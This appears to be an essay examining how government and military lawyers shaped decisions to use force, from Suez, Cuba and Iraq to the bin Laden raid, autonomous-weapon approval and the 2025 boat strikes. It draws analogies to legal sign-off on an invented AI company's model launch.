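Kennedy secretly recorded many of these meetings. On 22 October, he told congressional leaders that if the OAS refused its support, the United States would have to mount an "illegal" blockade, although he also said he might then consider declaring war. He plainly wanted the OAS resolution but did not make it a condition for going ahead.

His objection to declaring war was also mainly political and military. Similarly, Colman finds that the veto was only one of several reasons the government did not go to the UN first. The process would also have been slow, and other countries might have compared the Soviet missiles in Cuba with American missiles in Turkey.

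Historians have been sceptical about the legal case. Colman quotes Robert Weisbrot, who called the word "quarantine" a "velvet wrap" around a show of naval power, and Barton Bernstein, who thought American economic aid had helped to secure the OAS vote. Some officials doubted it at the time. Richard Gardner, who worked at the American mission to the UN, wrote privately that calling a blockade by another name could not justify it. Most American jurists who published an opinion in the next year or two thought the quarantine was lawful, but they were judging their own government soon after it had succeeded.

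There is fairly good evidence that lawyers influenced how Kennedy carried out the blockade, because Colman connects particular features of it to particular memoranda. There is much less evidence that they led him to choose a blockade over an air strike. The features they influenced could still have mattered. A Soviet captain told to turn around has less reason to fight than one whose ship the navy tries to seize, and allied governments found it easier to defend a policy with OAS support. Just Security goes further and treats the multilateral response as an important part of how the crisis ended.

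### Iraq: from January to 17 March

In November 2002, the Security Council passed Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm. Britain's lawyers had to decide whether Britain could lawfully invade if Iraq failed to comply, or whether the Council first had to pass another resolution. Those who thought no further resolution was needed relied on the "revival argument". The Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990, after the invasion of Kuwait, and they argued that a serious breach of the later ceasefire terms could revive that authority.

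Lord Goldsmith, the Attorney General, decided whether the Iraq war was lawful, which effectively gave him a power of sign-off. Tony Blair, the prime minister, later testified that Britain could not have taken part if Goldsmith had advised that the war was unlawful. Windsor (2019), in *The special responsibility of government lawyers and the Iraq inquiry*, recounts that Goldsmith had asked to be involved early so that he would not face a yes-or-no question at the last moment. The Ministerial Code already required ministers to consult the Law Officers "in good time", before the government had committed itself to a critical decision (Kyriakides, *The Advisory Functions of the Attorney-General*).

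The government did not follow it. An official inquiry under Sir John Chilcot, which reported in 2016, reconstructed the sequence:

- **9 December 2002:** the Foreign Office formally asked Goldsmith for advice, but told him not to respond immediately.
- **January 2003:** he gave written advice. His view at this stage was that Britain needed a further resolution.
- **Late January and February:** he discussed the resolution's history with Britain's ambassador to the UN, the Foreign Secretary, Jack Straw, and American government lawyers.
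- **27 February:** until this date, according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary*, Blair's office could not be sure that Goldsmith would accept any basis for war without a further resolution.
- **7 March:** his formal advice set out competing interpretations and accepted that there was a "reasonable case" for going ahead.
- **13 March:** he decided that the "better view" was that a further resolution was unnecessary.
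- **17 March:** he presented this conclusion to the Cabinet and published a short answer in Parliament.

Goldsmith may have had good reasons to change his mind, since the diplomats who had negotiated Resolution 1441 knew things about it that he did not. In *Full text*, his advice of 7 March, Goldsmith (2005) described the ambassador's and Straw's information about the negotiations as valuable. But everyone on that list of people he consulted worked for one of the two governments preparing to invade. By March, he also knew that an answer of "no" would stop British forces that were ready to fight. Windsor thinks the record strongly suggests that Goldsmith was under considerable pressure. Goldsmith has maintained that he reached his own view.

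The revival argument also depended on whether Iraq had in fact failed to take its final opportunity. On 14 March, Goldsmith's office wrote to Blair's office that there had to be strong evidence of this, and the reply the next day gave Blair's view that Iraq had failed to take it. The Iraq Inquiry's *Advice on the legal basis for military action* found it unclear what grounds Blair relied on. A week before this exchange, Goldsmith had advised that the views of the international weapons inspectors would be highly significant, but neither letter mentioned those views.

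This was a serious weakness in the sign-off. It was as if the general counsel at the invented AI company had approved Wednesday's launch on condition that the model was safe, then taken the chief executive's word that it was, without asking the outside testers.

### What the Cabinet heard, and who dissented

On 16 March, a group of lawyers and officials met to prepare the public explanation. Sir Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, later said they were in "advocacy mode". A colleague agreed, telling the Iraq Inquiry that they already knew Goldsmith's view and were working out how to present it simply. Explaining a decision is not improper, but the lawyers were preparing a case for one side of the advice before ministers had heard it.

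The next day, the Cabinet heard Goldsmith's conclusion without seeing his advice of 7 March, which had discussed the opposing interpretation. One witness told the Iraq Inquiry that he could not see how ministers could have examined the basis for the Attorney General's judgement that the war was lawful. Margaret Beckett, a Cabinet minister, said that ministers had been free to ask questions and that she was not surprised to learn of his earlier reservations. But a minister who does not know that the lawyer had doubts ten days earlier is less likely to ask about them. In the Robodebt case, the Australian Cabinet also received a conclusion without the legal advice behind it.

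The Foreign Office's lawyers had disagreed throughout. Wood warned early on that Britain "wouldn't have a leg to stand on" if it relied on the revival argument. When he corrected Straw's understanding of the law, Straw replied, "I note your advice, but I do not accept it." Goldsmith then wrote to Straw to defend Wood, insisting that government lawyers must give the advice they believe in. Windsor notes that the Inquiry thought this intervention justified. The letter protected Wood's right to disagree, but Goldsmith's opinion still overrode his.

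Wood stayed in his post, but his deputy, Elizabeth Wilmshurst, asked for early retirement on 18 March because she considered the invasion unlawful. She had spent almost 30 years in public service. Her departure did not delay the invasion. Parliament approved the war the same day, and her resignation letter became public only in 2005.

Wood and Wilmshurst told the Inquiry that government lawyers should be especially cautious when no court is likely to rule on their advice, because nobody else will correct a mistake. They thought a "reasonable case" was too weak a basis for war. The same argument could apply to an AI release, since a court will usually consider the release only after the model has caused harm.

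The Inquiry concluded that the circumstances in which the government decided it had a legal basis for war were "far from satisfactory". It did not decide whether the war was legal, which Chilcot said only a properly constituted and internationally recognised court could do (Scottish Legal News' *Iraq Inquiry*). Blair and Straw should have asked Goldsmith for advice at key stages during the negotiations on Resolution 1441. He could then have told them which wording would make a second resolution unnecessary, but by March he could only interpret the wording they had agreed to.

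| | Suez, 1956 | Cuba, 1962 | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment of entry | Official lawyers advised early, but Eden left them out of the final plan; Kilmuir took part throughout | Legal memoranda a month before the crisis; lawyers joined the discussion before Kennedy announced the blockade | Formal request in December; final view a week before the invasion |
| Access to facts | Official lawyers did not know about the agreement with Israel | Lawyers knew the main options and the reasons for them | Negotiating history came from British and American officials; Blair judged whether Iraq was in breach |
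| Written record | Clear objections, which the Cabinet does not seem to have discussed | Memoranda and recorded meetings | Long advice on 7 March, but only a short version for the Cabinet |
| Effect on the choice | None visible from the official lawyers; Kilmuir made the invasion easier to defend | Affected the form of the blockade and how the government authorised it; no clear effect on the decision to act | Goldsmith's approval allowed Britain to take part |

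### Whether the lawyers made the difference

The lawyers' involvement may not explain why Kennedy avoided a war and Eden started one that failed. Leaders choose how to involve lawyers, and that choice may depend on what they already want. Eden expected Fitzmaurice to object, so he excluded him. Kennedy, who included his lawyers, was looking for a response that left room for negotiation and was already considering a trade involving the American missiles in Turkey, so a lawyer offering a limited blockade with regional support was useful to him.

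A calculation with invented numbers shows how misleading this could be. Suppose 100 leaders are reluctant to use force, 100 are eager, and lawyers influence none of them. In a crisis, 80 per cent of the reluctant leaders and 20 per cent of the eager ones choose a limited response. Seventy-five of the reluctant leaders bring in lawyers early, but only 25 of the eager ones do.

Of the 100 leaders who bring in lawyers early, 65 would choose a limited response (75 × 0.8 + 25 × 0.2). Of the 100 who do not, 35 would (25 × 0.8 + 75 × 0.2). Anyone comparing the two groups would think that early legal advice nearly doubled the share choosing a limited response, even though the advice had no effect.

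Historians would need cases in which an eager leader involved lawyers early, or a reluctant one kept them out, to separate the two explanations. Iraq comes closest to the first, because Blair was prepared to use force and accepted that he needed his Attorney General's approval. The invasion went ahead, which counts against the idea that a lawyer's presence is enough to prevent military action. But Goldsmith's formal advice came so late that the case can't show what effect an earlier opinion would have had.

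Success is also an unreliable sign of a good decision. If a Soviet submarine had sunk an American ship on the blockade line, historians might describe the same legal preparation as a distraction from the danger of nuclear war. The Suez invasion failed largely because President Eisenhower opposed it and put economic pressure on Britain. With his support it might have succeeded, and Fitzmaurice would still have been right about the law.

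Comparing two of Kennedy's own decisions partly avoids the problem, because the leader is the same. In April 1961, he approved the invasion of Cuba by exiles at the Bay of Pigs, which ended in disaster. According to Frontline, he kept Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN, out of the discussions so that Stevenson could honestly deny that the United States was involved. In the missile crisis eighteen months later, Kennedy consulted more widely and made a better decision. This makes it more plausible that the way a leader organises advice itself affects the decision. But Kennedy had also changed after the first failure, and this time a mistake could have started a nuclear war.

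## What government and military lawyers report about their own influence

Most American national security decisions of the past thirty years are still secret, so researchers studying lawyers' influence on them have to ask the people involved. Those people can describe how the system works from day to day, which the records of a single crisis often leave out. But most of them are lawyers, so they may overstate their own influence.

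### The legal adviser and the Lawyers Group

American presidents settle questions of war and intelligence in the National Security Council (NSC), whose members include the vice president and the secretaries of state and defence. Baker explains in *Staying Left of Boom* that the name also covers the committees that prepare those decisions and the staff who serve them. Baker once served on that staff as the NSC's legal adviser. The staff have no authority of their own, but people listen to them because they are close to the president.

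The modern adviser's post came out of the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s. Members of the NSC staff secretly sold weapons to Iran and used some of the money to help the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, although Congress had restricted such help. The staff had a legal opinion that cleared their work with the contras, and investigators found a copy in the safe of Oliver North, who ran the operation. The opinion's author, Bretton Sciaroni, later told congressional investigators that he had interviewed North for five minutes and the NSC's counsel for half an hour. He was denied access to crucial documents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Attorney Gave North Opinion on Little Data* (1987).

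Richard Willard, who served in the Reagan administration, agreed with an official inquiry that the process had lacked adequate legal advice. He attributed this partly to the administration's failure to deal with leaks. Officials who fear leaks tell fewer people, and they are tempted to leave out a lawyer who might object.

*National Security Lawyering in the Post-War Era* (Hathaway 2021) describes how the government then created the post of NSC legal adviser, and later a working group of lawyers to review covert operations, which grew into the Lawyers Group. Hathaway interviewed nearly two dozen lawyers who had worked at the highest levels between the 1970s and the Trump administration. She had also spent a year in the Pentagon general counsel's office, in 2014 and 2015. Jennifer Marett had earlier traced the history of the legal adviser's post, using documents and interviews with several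 people who had held it.

### How a question reached the president

Under President Obama, lawyers settled most questions without taking them to the Lawyers Group. A Pentagon lawyer responsible for Syria, for example, spoke at least once a day to the officials who made Syria policy. If they proposed something routine, she could answer immediately.

According to Hathaway, the agency leading on an issue could bring a new and difficult question to the group, or several agencies' lawyers could run into it together because their clients were preparing for the same meeting. A proposal went first to a committee of deputy secretaries, then to a committee of the secretaries, and finally to the president and the full Council. The lawyers tried to keep pace with these meetings, although the papers sometimes arrived only hours beforehand. By the last stage, they had usually agreed on whether the plan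 was lawful and, if they had concerns, how to address them while achieving what the officials wanted.

The NSC legal adviser then gave the group's view to the Council, often from a "non-paper", a summary of a few pages with a handful of citations, no signatures and often no date.

The lawyers had a reason to keep their advice informal, because formal opinions could become public. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel traditionally writes the government's most authoritative legal opinions, and several of them had become public, including those on interrogation. A court also ordered the office to release its opinion on killing Anwar al-Aulaqi, an American citizen whom the government accused of terrorism. Hathaway thinks this probably made officials warier of asking for formal opinions. Data-breach lawyers who tell investigators not to write a report also fear disclosure.

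### Why Hathaway thinks the process is not enough

Hathaway treats the Obama years as the best case because the president was a constitutional lawyer and the agencies' most senior lawyers regularly attended the group's meetings. She still concludes that the process could not protect the rule of law.

One reason is secrecy. The group relied on its own earlier decisions, which outsiders had never seen or criticised. If each decision went slightly further than the last, the lawyers could end up far from what anyone else thought the law was. An AI company's lawyers could drift in the same way. If they decide in March that tests count as finished when they are 90 per cent complete, then in June accepting 80 per cent may look like a small step.

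The group also worked by consensus, which in theory gave every agency's lawyer a veto. In practice, nobody wanted to be the one who left the president without an answer. Hathaway thinks lawyers sometimes raised concerns tentatively and dropped them quickly, or did not raise them at all. Nobody signed the summary, so no individual had to answer for it. The peer pressure that DeRosa and Regan admire in the group could also discourage a lawyer from making a good argument that nobody else supports.

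Courts and Congress rarely corrected the group's mistakes. Members of Congress have sued eight times to make presidents obey the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that limits military action without congressional approval, and judges dismissed every suit.

According to Hathaway's article, John Brennan, who received the group's legal advice as Obama's counterterrorism adviser, told the journalist Charlie Savage that its interpretations had never stopped the administration from doing something it thought was in the country's interests. When Savage asked another adviser, Ben Rhodes, for a counterexample, Rhodes could think of only one. Brennan had wanted to bring a Hezbollah commander from Iraq to the United States for trial, and the lawyers said there was no legal way to do it without Iraq's consent. The Americans handed the man over to Iraq, which later released him.

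Hathaway acknowledges that Brennan may have underestimated the lawyers, because they could have removed unlawful options before he saw them. If junior lawyers talked their colleagues out of 10 of every 100 proposals, and the Lawyers Group approved all 90 that reached Brennan's level, he could honestly but wrongly say that lawyers never stopped anything.

Savage has suggested that lawyers may also help questionable policies survive. According to Columbia Law School's *Inside Obama's Post-9/11 Presidency* (2015), he said in a talk at Columbia that the large number of lawyers in Obama's White House helps explain why it kept many of President Bush's most controversial security policies. A lawyer who finds fault with a policy may think her job is to give it a better legal basis, whereas someone else might drop it.

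The arrangement was also a custom, so a new president could ignore it. Hathaway found many signs that the first Trump administration often did. She therefore proposes remedies from outside the executive branch. For example, congressional committees could demand a written legal explanation of a decision and sue a president who failed to get legally required approval. An AI company's board could likewise demand a written legal explanation from its general counsel.

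Hathaway criticises a process she took part in. People who exaggerate their influence do not usually conclude that their work was inadequate, so her criticism is more persuasive than praise would have been.

### Four lawyers and the bin Laden raid

In May 2011, American commandos killed Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, in Pakistan. Only four lawyers had prepared the legal advice. Newser's *Meet the Lawyers Who Justified Killing Osama bin Laden* names them as Mary DeRosa of the National Security Council, Stephen Preston of the CIA, Jeh Johnson of the Pentagon and James Crawford, who advised the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

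Days before the raid that killed Osama bin Laden, four federal lawyers wrote five secret memos. They did their own research, wrote on secure laptops and sent drafts to one another by courier. They could not consult their aides. The attorney general, Eric Holder, heard about the raid only when it was about to happen, according to ABA Journal's *Book*. Savage (2015), in *How 4 Federal Lawyers Paved the Way to Kill Osama bin Laden*, reports that the lawyers' analysis allowed the government to enter Pakistan without that country's consent, authorise a lethal mission, delay telling Congress and bury bin Laden at sea.

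Preston said the memos would be useful "particularly if the operation goes terribly badly" (Today's General Counsel's *Lawyers Pivotal In Bin Laden's Assassination* (2015)), which sounds like preparing a defence. A writer at Just Security objects to the idea that the lawyers were there to give the raid legal cover, and sees the episode as an attempt to keep the president's promise to act within the law. Both readings could be true, because a lawyer can reach an honest conclusion and also want a record of it in case people later accuse her of inventing it.

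It is harder to tell whether the advice affected the decision. The lawyers approved everything the planners wanted to do, which could mean either that the plan was lawful or that the lawyers were deferring to the planners. Savage's account also relies on unnamed officials, who may have wanted the public to know how careful they had been.

The small group excluded people with relevant knowledge. The raid meant entering another country without permission, but nobody in the group was from the State Department. emptywheel's *Obama Bypassed OLC on Bin Laden Killing* points out that the group also left out Caroline Krass, who was then running the Office of Legal Counsel. DeRosa, who later wrote in favour of having lawyers from many agencies debate a question, was one of the four. She would probably say that the secrecy was exceptional and that a leak could have let bin Laden escape.

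Even so, Baker contrasts the process before the raid with the one that led to the CIA's harsh interrogations. He says the most controversial counterterrorism measures bypassed the normal reviews, and nobody from Washington seems to have gone to see how the interrogators were applying the policy. The 2002 interrogation opinions also came from a small circle of lawyers, so the size of the group alone cannot explain the difference, but the four raid lawyers at least worked for four different offices.

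An AI company could face a similar choice during an incident if an attacker is still in its network and might be reading its email. It would be sensible to decide beforehand which lawyers to include in a secret discussion, and to choose at least one for her expertise. In an emergency, the chief executive is more likely to choose people he already trusts.

### The best view, or a reasonable one

The Office of Legal Counsel promises to give its "best understanding of what the law requires", even if this stops the government from doing what it wants. Under this standard, the lawyer has to ask what an impartial judge would decide. A looser test is whether an argument for the policy is "legally available", meaning that a lawyer could plausibly make it. Hathaway thinks members of the Lawyers Group could slip into using the looser test because the group never adopted a formal standard. Lord Goldsmith's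 move to a "reasonable case" for invading Iraq shows how much can depend on which test a lawyer uses.

Bauer, who was White House counsel under Obama, opposes making the best view of the law binding in a national security crisis. He argues that a hard question sometimes has no single best answer, and that lawyers who claim to disagree about the law are often disagreeing about policy. He also thinks lawyers do not work this way under pressure. In one of his examples, from 1940, President Roosevelt wanted to trade destroyers to Britain for military bases without asking Congress. Roosevelt's lawyers helped make the policy as well as find a legal basis for it, and were open about wanting it to succeed.

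Bauer would let lawyers offer any reasonable reading of the law that they hold in good faith. The White House counsel or another senior lawyer could lead the work, consulting policymakers more closely. The Office of Legal Counsel would contribute, but its opinion would not be final. In return, the government would have to publish a detailed account of its legal position and of how its lawyers reached it.

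This whole proposal depends on publication, because outsiders can't judge whether a reading of the law is reasonable if they never see it. Yet the government lawyers Hathaway describes were moving towards short, unsigned papers that were harder for outsiders to obtain. A president could easily adopt Bauer's looser standard without publishing the readings it allows.

DeRosa (2018) replied that the best view is worth keeping as a "regulative ideal", a standard that people should aim for even if they sometimes miss it. Aiming for it probably makes a lawyer look for the arguments against her view instead of stopping at the first reasonable argument she finds. Fonzone and Remus (2018) also responded to Bauer. All four had advised the Obama administration, but their shared experience did not lead to agreement about how White House lawyers should work.

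Bauer had a personal connection to the dispute. The War Powers Resolution generally requires a president to end "hostilities" after 60 days if Congress has not approved them. In 2011, the administration wanted to keep bombing Libya past that limit and concluded that the operation did not count as hostilities, although an earlier opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel had appeared to assume that it did. Other senior government lawyers disagreed with the new reading. In *Executive Branch Crisis Lawyering*, Jack Goldsmith (the American law professor, not the British Attorney General) calls it "credible" or "available". Bauer told Goldsmith that he and his staff had developed it with the State Department's lawyers and that he considered it reasonable.

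Bauer was therefore defending a standard that his own work would meet. He may still be right, and the administration did defend its reading in public before a Senate committee, as he thinks it should. But "reasonable" is a loose standard if it can cover the claim that months of bombing are not hostilities.

### What the clients remember

For *Lawyering the Presidency* (2022), Deborah Pearlstein surveyed more than three dozen former security officials, from cabinet secretaries to senior NSC staff, about the legal advice they received on decisions to use force. This is an important improvement on asking lawyers, since clients have less reason to exaggerate how much the lawyer mattered.

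The officials confirmed that lawyers were almost always present. Both Republicans and Democrats said they felt obliged to consult the lawyers, and more than half remembered a lawyer surprising them or telling them no at least once. That is more influence than Brennan described. But "at least once" could mean one refusal in a career of hundreds of decisions, so we can't tell how often lawyers changed the outcome.

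Pearlstein also found that legal advice sometimes stopped officials from acting, but could also push them toward acting. Some officials who would have liked to involve Congress became more willing to go ahead alone when told that the law did not require it. Some wanted an excuse not to use force, and lost it when the lawyers said that force was legal.

All of this could happen in an AI company. At the invented meeting about Wednesday's launch, the head of security might be inclined to wait for the outside testers, but drop the idea when the general counsel says that no law requires it. The general counsel's answer is correct, and it makes the launch more likely. But if the chief executive secretly wants a reason to delay, "the lawyers won't allow it" is easier to tell investors than "I was worried". A lawyer who understands both effects will say clearly that a launch can be lawful and still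 be a bad idea.

When several lawyers can answer the same question, a leader can also choose the one who gives the answer he wants. Pearlstein cites other scholars who warn that this became easier as legal advice spread across more agencies. Requiring every lawyer to agree makes it harder. Suppose each of five lawyers has a 20 per cent chance of approving a doubtful plan, and they decide independently. A president who needs one approval will get it 67 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). If he needs all five, he will get them about 0.03 per cent of the time (0.2⁵).

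Real lawyers talk to one another and work for the same president, so the difference would be smaller. Hathaway's point about consensus suggests it could be much smaller, because the fifth lawyer may approve because the other four have. Still, a company that consults three law firms should tell its board what all three advised.

Pearlstein's survey may overstate lawyers' influence. Officials who ordered people's deaths would probably rather remember that they took legal advice seriously, and those who thought lawyers were a nuisance may have been less willing to answer a law professor's survey. Pearlstein considers this possibility but points out that the officials described consulting lawyers as standard practice across many agencies and gave quite different reasons for doing it.

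Secrecy is harder to overcome because former officials cannot discuss classified operations freely, and those operations may include the cases where lawyers mattered most or were absent. An inspector with a security clearance could audit a random sample of proposals and publish only the totals.

### Legal advisers in the armed forces

Lawyers also advise commanders in the field. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war, requires countries to make legal advisers available "when necessary" to commanders "at the appropriate level". The treaty does not oblige commanders to ask for advice or follow it, so it guarantees lawyers less than a seat in the decision group would. The United States has not ratified the treaty, but its own rules also require legal advisers.

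Laura Dickinson studied what makes such advice effective in *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), based on interviews with American military lawyers who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. She identified four conditions:

- the lawyers work closely with the troops and take part in their operations
- they understand the rules and are committed to the values behind them
- they have a separate chain of senior lawyers to turn to for support
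- they can help to reward people who follow the rules or penalise those who break them

The first and third conditions can work against each other. A lawyer who lives with a brigade learns what the commander is planning and earns his trust, but she may also start to see everything his way. The separate chain gives her a senior lawyer to call who doesn't work with him every day. Corporate lawyers rarely have such a chain. An AI company's general counsel usually has no senior lawyer above her and might have to rely on an outside firm that she chose herself.

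Pearlstein lists Dickinson's study among those that rely on lawyers' accounts of their own work. The lawyers interviewed could describe times when a commander took their advice, but they could not know what the commander would have done without it. Interviews with lawyers whom commanders had ignored, or with the commanders themselves, would provide a useful comparison.

### Approving an autonomous weapon

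The Pentagon's procedure for approving autonomous weapons closely resembles an AI release decision. Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further human intervention. These weapons must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive exempts some systems from senior review, such as supervised weapons that defend a ship against incoming missiles, but other autonomous weapons need approval twice.

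| Stage | Officials who must approve | Legal work required |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | A preliminary legal review |
| Before the military fields the weapon | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | A full legal review |

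The lawyers coordinate both reviews with the Pentagon's general counsel. In an urgent case, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review but not the legal one. Lawyers therefore have a more secure role here than in any of the six AI companies' frameworks described earlier, none of which requires a legal review before a company starts to develop a model.

The early review may be the more valuable of the two. If a drone cannot reliably recognise a surrendering soldier, engineers can still change the design at that stage, before the government has spent billions of dollars on it.

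The lawyer still has no vote, and her review is fairly narrow. She mainly determines whether the law prohibits the weapon and whether troops could use it lawfully. A weapon can pass this review and still be likely to fail in a crowded city, a risk that the testers and the three officials must judge. The Pentagon does not routinely publish these reviews, so outsiders can't count how many weapons the lawyers have changed or stopped.

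### The dismissals and boat strikes of 2025

In February 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the army and the air force and sought a new one for the navy. He said he wanted lawyers who gave sound constitutional advice and did not act as "roadblocks" to the president's orders. Hegseth, a former infantry officer, had long argued that overcautious legal rules put American soldiers in danger. A lawyer who wrongly forbids an attack may indeed cause deaths on her own side.

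American law forbids Pentagon officials to interfere with the independent advice of these lawyers, but the two men still lost their jobs. Their removal weakened Dickinson's third condition, because a captain who objects to a commander's plan relies on senior lawyers to support her. She now knows that the most senior ones can lose their posts without any public finding that their advice was wrong. No published study measures whether junior lawyers now object less often.

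That September, American forces began attacking boats that the administration said were carrying drugs, first in the Caribbean and later in the Pacific. By the end of the year, they had killed more than 100 people. The administration argues that the United States is in an armed conflict with drug cartels and may attack them as it would an enemy force. The Office of Legal Counsel wrote an opinion supporting the strikes. Many specialists in the laws of war reject the argument and say the military was killing criminal suspects who posed no immediate threat.

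NBC News, citing unnamed sources, reported in November 2025 that the senior lawyer at Southern Command, the military headquarters for the region, had raised concerns in August that the strikes could be unlawful, and that more senior officials had overruled him. The Pentagon denied that any lawyer who knew about the operations had raised concerns with lawyers in the chain of command about the strikes carried out so far. Because the denial referred only to strikes already carried out, it may not cover a warning given in August, before the first strike.

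If NBC's account is right, the lawyer escalated the problem before anyone had acted, in line with the professional rules. But escalation is much less useful when the most senior officials set the policy.

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion also limited what other lawyers could usefully discuss. Once the office had accepted that an armed conflict existed, a lawyer advising on a particular strike would mostly ask whether it followed the rules for armed conflict. The first strike, on 2 September, left two survivors in the water with the wreckage, and a second strike killed them. The second strike raised legal questions even under those rules, because the Pentagon's manual on the laws of war uses an order to fire on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order.

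Admiral Frank Bradley, who ordered the second strike, defended it to members of Congress in December, and the administration maintained that it was a lawful attack on the boat and its remaining cargo. After watching the video, some Republican members called the strike lawful, while some Democrats said they were deeply disturbed. Bradley had reportedly consulted a military lawyer before giving the order. If so, the lawyer was available at the right level and time, as Article 82 requires. The public can't judge whether the advice restrained Bradley or merely reassured him without knowing what he asked, what the lawyer could see on the screen and what the lawyer told him.
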